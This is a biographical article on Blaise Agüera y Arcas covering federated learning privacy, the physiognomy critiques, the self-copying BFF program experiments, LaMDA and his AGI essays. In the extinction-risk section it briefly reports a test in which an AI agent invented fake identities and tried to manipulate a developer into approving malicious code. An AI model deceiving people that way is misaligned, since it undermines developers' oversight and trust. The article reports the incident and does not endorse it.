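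The best evidence that Agüera y Arcas was a co-inventor is a patent. *Systems and Methods of Distributed Optimization* (McMahan, Konecny and colleagues, 2017) traces its application to a provisional filing of 16 October 2015, before either paper appeared, and names five inventors: McMahan, Jakub Konečný, Moore, Ramage and Agüera y Arcas. In his thesis, Konečný also thanks McMahan and Agüera y Arcas in particular for their trust and support, which suggests that Agüera y Arcas backed the project as well as contributing to it. "Co-invented" is therefore fair, but "invented", with no other names, leaves out at least four people. None of these documents shows which ideas were his.

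### What a model update can reveal

McMahan and Ramage wrote in 2017 that federated learning worked "all while ensuring privacy". That was too strong, for a reason the 2016 paper had already explained in a footnote. If a model has one weight for each word in the dictionary, and a phone sends back the changes to those weights computed from its user's typing, the changes reveal which words the user typed, because only the weights for those words change.

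The problem is easy to see in logistic regression, a simple model that predicts a yes-or-no answer. For one example, the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the correction, is

g = (p − y) x

where x is the example written as numbers, y is the right answer and p is the model's prediction. The update is just a scaled copy of the data, as *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (2023) points out. Larger models mix many examples together, which makes recovery harder but not impossible. Suliman and Leith (2022), in *Two Models are Better than One*, attacked the kind of model Gboard used for next-word prediction. They recovered the words a user had typed with high accuracy, and often their order, which gave them whole sentences. Training in small batches and adding noise on the phone did not stop them.

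Secure aggregation protects individual updates by letting the server see only their total. In a simplified version, two phones agree on a secret number, say 30. One phone adds it to its update of 5 and sends 35, while the other subtracts it from its update of 7 and sends −23. Neither message reveals the phone's update on its own, but the two add up to 12, the correct total. Google's protocol does this across hundreds or thousands of phones and tolerates unreliable connections. When McMahan and Ramage announced the Gboard test, however, Google had not yet put the protocol into production, so users had to trust the company to average their updates immediately and not store them.

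Even a correct total can produce a model that has memorised something private. *Federated Learning Of Out-Of-Vocabulary Words* (2019), which describes how Gboard learned words missing from its dictionary, acknowledges this risk. Differential privacy addresses it by limiting how much one person can affect the result, usually by capping each update and adding random noise to the total. Formally, a training procedure M is differentially private if

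P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and any set S of possible models. If ε and δ are small, someone who examines the finished model can learn very little about whether a particular person took part. More noise gives a smaller ε but usually a less accurate model.

Secure aggregation hides a phone's update from the server, and differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from the finished model. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) describes a multi-year effort to bring both to the keyboard.

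The claims have since become more careful. *TechDispatch #1/2025* (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), calls federated learning promising and says that it "mitigates" privacy risks because raw data stays where it is. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) announced a technique meant to show outsiders exactly how Google processes user data. In October 2026, Google Research's *Toward provably private learning from federated data* announced a new training system with privacy guarantees that outsiders can verify.

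The new system moves computation from the phone to the server to make training faster and more accurate and to include more devices. It relies on trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that are designed to keep even the server's owner from seeing the data inside. In 2016, the main protection was that training happened on the phone. Users now have to rely more on the sealed hardware and on outsiders checking what runs in it.

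### Art and faces

In 2016 Agüera y Arcas founded Artists and Machine Intelligence, a Google programme that pairs artists with engineers. He gave the keynote at its first public exhibition, at the Gray Area arts centre in San Francisco that February. In May he gave a TED talk on using neural networks to generate images.

In 2017, Agüera y Arcas wrote *Physiognomy's New Clothes* with Margaret Mitchell, a machine learning researcher at Google, and Alexander Todorov, a psychologist at Princeton. The paper criticised research that claimed to identify criminals from photographs of their faces. It compared such work to physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from facial features, and described its links to scientific racism. A model trained on unrepresentative photographs can learn differences in expression or clothing and label them as differences in character.

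That September Michal Kosinski and Yilun Wang of Stanford released a study reporting that software could often tell from dating-site photographs whether a person was gay. A psychology journal had accepted the paper, but its editors reviewed it again after a public outcry, according to Undark's *Facing Facts* (2017). Kosinski and Wang suggested that the software might be detecting the effects of prenatal hormones on the shape of the face.

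Agüera y Arcas, Mitchell and Todorov answered in January 2018 with *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* They had surveyed 8,000 Americans online about their appearance and habits, and found that gay and straight people differed on average in makeup, glasses and facial hair. Given pairs of women, one lesbian and one straight, they guessed that the one wearing eyeshadow was straight, and tossed a coin if both or neither wore it. This crude rule was right 63% of the time. Adding six more yes-or-no questions raised that to 70%, compared with 71% for Kosinski and Wang's software, which used a single photograph.

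The survey shows that software could reach about that accuracy for women without detecting anything about the shape of the face. It does not show that Kosinski and Wang's software worked this way, since the survey used people's descriptions of themselves and the software analysed photographs of other people. But anyone who claims a biological cause would first have to rule out makeup, glasses and the angle of the camera. Agüera y Arcas continued running surveys until 2021 and based his book *Who Are We Now?* (2023) on them.

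## Technology & Society and Paradigms of Intelligence: simulations and public argument

In October 2023 Agüera y Arcas was a vice president and fellow at Google Research, where he led an organisation working on basic research, products and infrastructure for AI, according to the author note to an essay he wrote with the computer scientist Peter Norvig. The note does not mention Technology & Society, so he probably became its chief technology officer later, though no source gives the date. Paradigms of Intelligence (Pi), the research group he founded, existed by June 2024, when he and six Google colleagues listed it as their affiliation on a paper.

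Agüera y Arcas was still vice president, Fellow and chief technology officer in late September 2026, according to the author note in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026). A chief technology officer usually oversees a whole company's technology, but his title covers only Technology & Society, which belongs to the part of Google that James Manyika, a senior vice president, runs along with Research and Labs. Since 2025 Agüera y Arcas has also been an external professor at the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for research on complex systems in New Mexico.

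His work just before Pi was more applied. Google Research's list of his publications includes papers on models that answer medical questions. Flan-PaLM scored 67.6% on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and the later Med-PaLM 2 scored up to 86.5%. Pi does basic research on neural computing, social behaviour, evolution and artificial life (the study of lifelike processes in software and other artificial media). In an interview with MIT's Poggio Lab, he compared today's AI to steam engines before Ludwig Boltzmann, when engineers could build them but physicists had not yet worked out the statistical theory of heat.

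### Self-copying programs from random bytes

Pi's best-known experiment begins with 131,072 computer programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), including James Evans of the University of Chicago, tested whether self-copying programs would appear if nobody wrote one or rewarded copying. Well-known earlier systems, such as Tierra and Avida, had started from a hand-written self-copying program.

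The programs are in BFF, an extension of Brainfuck, a language known for having almost no instructions. BFF has ten instructions, which move two pointers along a tape, add or subtract one, copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's, and mark the start and end of a loop. The other 246 byte values do nothing when the computer reaches them, though a zero can end a loop. A program shares its tape with the data it works on, so it can rewrite itself as it runs.

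In each round, or epoch, the computer pairs programs at random, joins each pair into one 128-byte tape and runs it from the first byte. It stops when the program ends or after it has read 8,192 characters. It then cuts the tape in half and returns both halves to the population, which the researchers call a soup. Usually this just scrambles a few bytes. But if the first program contains a loop that copies it over the second, the result is

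S + F → 2S

where S is the self-copier and F is any program it overwrites. Both copies can do the same in later rounds, so S can spread through the soup.

To detect a takeover, the researchers measured how much of the soup's order comes from repeated sequences:

C = H − K/n

H is the entropy of the individual bytes, which is high when many byte values are about equally common. K is the size of the soup after compression, and n is its length before compression. Random bytes hardly compress, so the two terms nearly cancel and C is close to zero. A soup full of copies compresses to almost nothing, so C jumps.

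The team also tagged every byte with its origin. In one run they traced the first self-copier to epoch 2,355. Zeros then spread through the soup before a new family of self-copiers took over.

They ran each of four versions 1,000 times:

| Starting soup | Epochs | Runs with a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Random, with occasional mutations | 16,000 | About 40% |
| Random, no mutations, fixed order of pairings | 16,000 | About 50% |
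| Random, stopped early | 128 | 0.3% |
| Random, plus one hand-written self-copier | 128 | 22% |

The short runs tested whether self-copiers were present by chance at the start. A single planted self-copier took over the soup within 128 epochs about a fifth of the time, but only three of the 1,000 runs without a planted one had a takeover that early. Most of the successful copiers must therefore have formed later. Self-copiers also arose in runs without mutations, so random changes to bytes were not necessary. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copiers arise mainly because programs modify themselves and each other.

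Similar takeovers happened in some other languages. In a version of Forth that allows a one-byte self-copier, self-copiers appeared within 1,000 epochs in nearly every run. With the instructions of the Z80, a real microprocessor, several generations of self-copiers replaced one another. SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, produced none after billions of executions. The shortest self-copier the researchers could write in it took 60 bytes. A modified SUBLEQ reduced that to 25, which was still too long for one to arise.

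Each additional byte that has to be exactly right makes a program 256 times less likely to arise by chance. A minimal copying loop in BFF has four bytes. Requiring 25 bytes instead of four makes a chance occurrence more than 10⁵⁰ times rarer, although other programs that work would reduce that figure.

### The 2026 re-test

In 2024 the team could detect a self-copier only after it had taken over. Pi later built a detector that runs a program against random partners for five generations, repeats the test nine times and counts how many bytes survive. Knierim, Versari, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues (2026) used it in *BFF* to find out when the first self-copier appears, whether or not it then spreads. They took up the question after Vassilis Papadopoulos pointed out that random search finds self-copiers quickly.

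They compared pairing with simply generating new random programs, and varied how often each byte value came up.

| Method | Programs tested before the first self-copier, on average |
|---|---|
| Pairing | 5,000,000 |
| New programs, all byte values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| New programs, bytes as common as those the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1,700,000 |
| New programs, half instructions and half other bytes | 450,000 |
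| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

Pairing beat blind sampling about sixfold but lost to every tuned mixture. Knierim and colleagues put the last mixture's advantage at about 25-fold, which is the ratio when counting interactions. Each interaction tests two programs, so the advantage is 53-fold by the measure in the table.

Pairing changes only one or two bytes in a hundred at a time, so comparing it with generating whole new programs might seem unfair. The researchers therefore also tried mutating one byte in a hundred. This took 440 million programs when all values were equally likely, far more than pairing. With the best mixture, it took 990,000, about a fifth as many as pairing.

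The comparison depends on who chooses the mixture, because somebody who knows which byte values are instructions has already done part of the search. Adding 64 helps because 64 is the distance from one program to the next. Pairing has neither advantage, but the result still overturns the idea that it is an unusually good way to find self-copiers, and Knierim and colleagues accept this. Pairing remains necessary for a takeover, since a program can overwrite another only when the two are paired.

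They also tested whether self-copiers need to grow by combining smaller pieces. The software cancelled any interaction that joined copied fragments beyond a set limit. Self-copiers still appeared, somewhat later when the limit was low and much later when it ruled out all copying, but they no longer took over the soup.

### What the experiment leaves out

The 2024 result shows that self-copying can begin and spread without a designed goal, but it is not evidence of how life began on Earth. BFF has a built-in copy instruction, and a computer outside the soup reads and executes every program. Early chemistry had to provide both the means of copying and the means of execution.

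Researchers outside Google have made related points. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that an organism in a program-based system copies only its description, because the rules of the simulated world produce the new organism from it. A living cell must also copy the machinery that does this. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) compares BFF with the "numerical organisms" of Nils Barricelli, a pioneer of artificial life. In both, self-copying structures arise from local interactions, but BFF relies on a fixed interpreter, while Barricelli's norms are themselves the rules of interaction.

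### Programs that calculate and agents that cooperate

A soup of self-copiers does nothing useful, so Pi next gave the programs a task. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) started with 524,288 random Z80 programs of 32 bytes each, split among 32 separate grids. Each grid had its own polynomial for the programs to calculate. A program that got the answer right was always eligible to interact, unless the researchers penalized it for long running times, while one that failed had a 30% chance of being eligible. Even when eligible, a program still had to copy itself to reproduce.

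The first self-copiers used all 32 bytes for copying, and the number of solved problems fell as they spread. A more compact kind, which needs only a few bytes, replaced them and left room for arithmetic. The same replacement happened without the problems, but more slowly. Programs that faced one hard problem in isolation consistently failed. They did much better when one pairing in twenty could cross between grids, because solutions to easy problems became starting points for hard ones. Unlike the 2024 experiment, this one has a designed goal for calculation, but it still has none for copying.

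Other Pi research looks for groups inside or among language models. One 2026 study on Google Research's list examined reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. It found more conflicting perspectives in these chains than in the output of ordinary models, along with questions, changes of viewpoint and reconciliation. The researchers call this a "society of thought" and attribute more than 60% of the models' advantage in accuracy to it. Labelling passages as different voices involves some interpretation, so a training experiment provides stronger evidence. Models that first practised on conversations improved faster than models trained only on answers, even when the conversations reached wrong solutions.

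*A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (2026), from the same list, examines cooperation between separate agents. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so classical theory predicts that both will defect. The researchers found that agents built on large general-purpose models settle on cooperation in such games. They explain this by the agents' similarity, since an agent that thinks its partner reasons as it does can treat its own decision as evidence of what the partner will decide.

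To see how this works, suppose two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator nothing. If q is the chance that the partner makes the same choice, the expected scores are

cooperate: 3q

defect: q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 4q

Cooperating is better when q is above 5/7, or about 71%. A classical game theorist would object that one player's choice doesn't cause the other's, so the correlation between them should not count. The agent also has to judge correctly how similar its partner is, and a partner that only pretends to reason the same way could exploit it.

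### LaMDA

Agüera y Arcas began writing about language models for a general audience before he founded Pi. In December 2021 he published *Do large language models understand us?*, an essay about LaMDA, a Google chatbot. He wrote that the question of when an "it" becomes a "who" has no objective answer.

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, said publicly that LaMDA was sentient. Agüera y Arcas and Jen Gennai, Google's head of responsible innovation, had looked into the claim and dismissed it. The dismissal is in slight tension with the essay, because if no objective answer exists, nobody can show that Lemoine was wrong, though a company can still reject a claim for lack of evidence. Agüera y Arcas was not hostile to the general idea. The same year The Economist published an essay of his under a headline about neural networks "making strides towards consciousness". In July he argued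 in Noema that the dispute over LaMDA's sentience was distracting people from other important issues.

He later helped to test one part of understanding, the ability to track nested beliefs such as "I think that you believe that she knows". In a 2025 study, he, the psychologist Robin Dunbar and others asked language models and adults questions about such beliefs. GPT-4 performed at about the adult level overall and better than adults at the sixth level of nesting. This shows that a model can track nested beliefs in written stories, which is less than Lemoine claimed.

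### Extinction risk and general intelligence

In July 2023 Agüera y Arcas, Blake Richards, Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar published *The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk*. They argued that focusing on human extinction in the distant future could keep people from dealing with the harm AI is doing to society now. Two months earlier, hundreds of researchers and executives, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, had signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

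The essay's argument depends on two assumptions, that the danger is remote and that attention to one kind of harm comes at the expense of the other. The first has become harder to defend. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that models are beginning to automate research. It also describes an Anthropic agent that invented fake identities during a test and tried to manipulate a real developer into approving malicious code. No known harm resulted, and an incident like this is far from extinction, but it is hard to call the danger it shows distant. The second assumption is also doubtful, since outside testing and limits on what agents may do can address both kinds of harm.

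Agüera y Arcas and Norvig published *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* three months after the extinction essay. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks, though writers disagree about how wide and how well. They argued that ChatGPT, Bard, LLaMA and Claude had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. They admitted that these models invented citations, repeated biases and made simple arithmetic mistakes, but pointed out that people have many of the same flaws. They expected later generations to see the 2023 models as the first true examples of AGI.

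Whether they were right depends mostly on how AGI is defined. The 2023 models could attempt almost any task in writing, which is enough if "general" refers to the range of tasks. Someone who expects AGI to do most of those tasks as reliably as a competent adult would say it had not arrived, and the errors the essay lists support that view. In August 2026, according to Axios, Google's leaders were still signalling that AGI was "within reach".

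Agüera y Arcas has continued to argue that general intelligence is already here and that current models genuinely understand, according to Metacast's *The Next Leap for Intelligence* (2026), a summary of a podcast from March. He also expected a growing collective intelligence to help with disease and climate change, supported by projects such as Project Suncatcher, Google's design for solar-powered computing in space.

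### The books and the case for "real" intelligence

*Who Are We Now?* (2023) drew on his surveys of Americans, but he used interviews about the book to talk about AI. He told The Stranger (2023), a Seattle newspaper, that AI is part of who we are and much more than a tool. The interviewer partly disagreed, arguing that any tool is more than a thing because it changes its user, as a dam changes the beaver.

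*What Is Intelligence?* followed in September 2025. According to CASBS, a research centre at Stanford, its first part is *What Is Life?*, which came out that March. Agüera y Arcas begins the longer book by observing that few mainstream authors call AI "real" intelligence, then adds, "I do." *Is There Anything “Artificial” About Artificial Intelligence?*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, summarises his thesis as the claim that intelligence is made of computation, so the right code is enough to create it. In an essay for the Long Now Foundation, he criticised intellectuals who put "learning" and "understanding" in scare quotes whenever a machine is involved.

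A reader can accept that brains compute and still reject the conclusion. In the classic objection, the philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a computer simulation of a rainstorm does not make anyone wet, so a simulation of thinking need not think. The usual reply is that thinking is more like arithmetic than rain, and a computer that simulates addition really does add. The book's thesis depends on this reply, which is more convincing for solving problems than for having experiences.

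The Poggio Lab interviewer called the book his favourite of the year and mentioned outstanding reviews from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and the neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski.

At Harvard's Berkman Klein Center that September, Agüera y Arcas argued that cooperation is the key to increasing complexity. Pi's own re-test has since shown that self-copiers in BFF appear without first combining smaller parts, which weakens one possible support for this view. Knierim and colleagues still think living things make powerful use of recombination, but they no longer regard pairing in BFF as a good model of it.

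### Statements in 2026

On 3 August 2026, Agüera y Arcas wrote in a post quoted by Axios that "our democracies, economies, and legal systems weren't built to absorb AI" at its current rate of progress. As in 2023, he was worried about society rather than extinction, but he now emphasized speed. The post does not show that he has changed his mind about existential risk.

In their September essay, Bratton and colleagues write that AGI "may arrive" through societies of agents whose combined abilities exceed those of any one model. This is hard to reconcile with Agüera y Arcas's claim that AGI is already here, unless the essay means a more capable kind of AGI or the wording is a compromise among its three authors. They want people to learn how to organise and govern these networks. Neely (2026), in *Agent networks*, quotes them as placing collective intelligence in the rules, procedures and feedback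 that connect the agents, and reports their view that performance doesn't depend directly on whether a person or an AI fills a role. Neely, a consultant on AI governance, agrees about the quality of the work but argues that a named person has to be responsible for the whole system, however the agents rearrange themselves.
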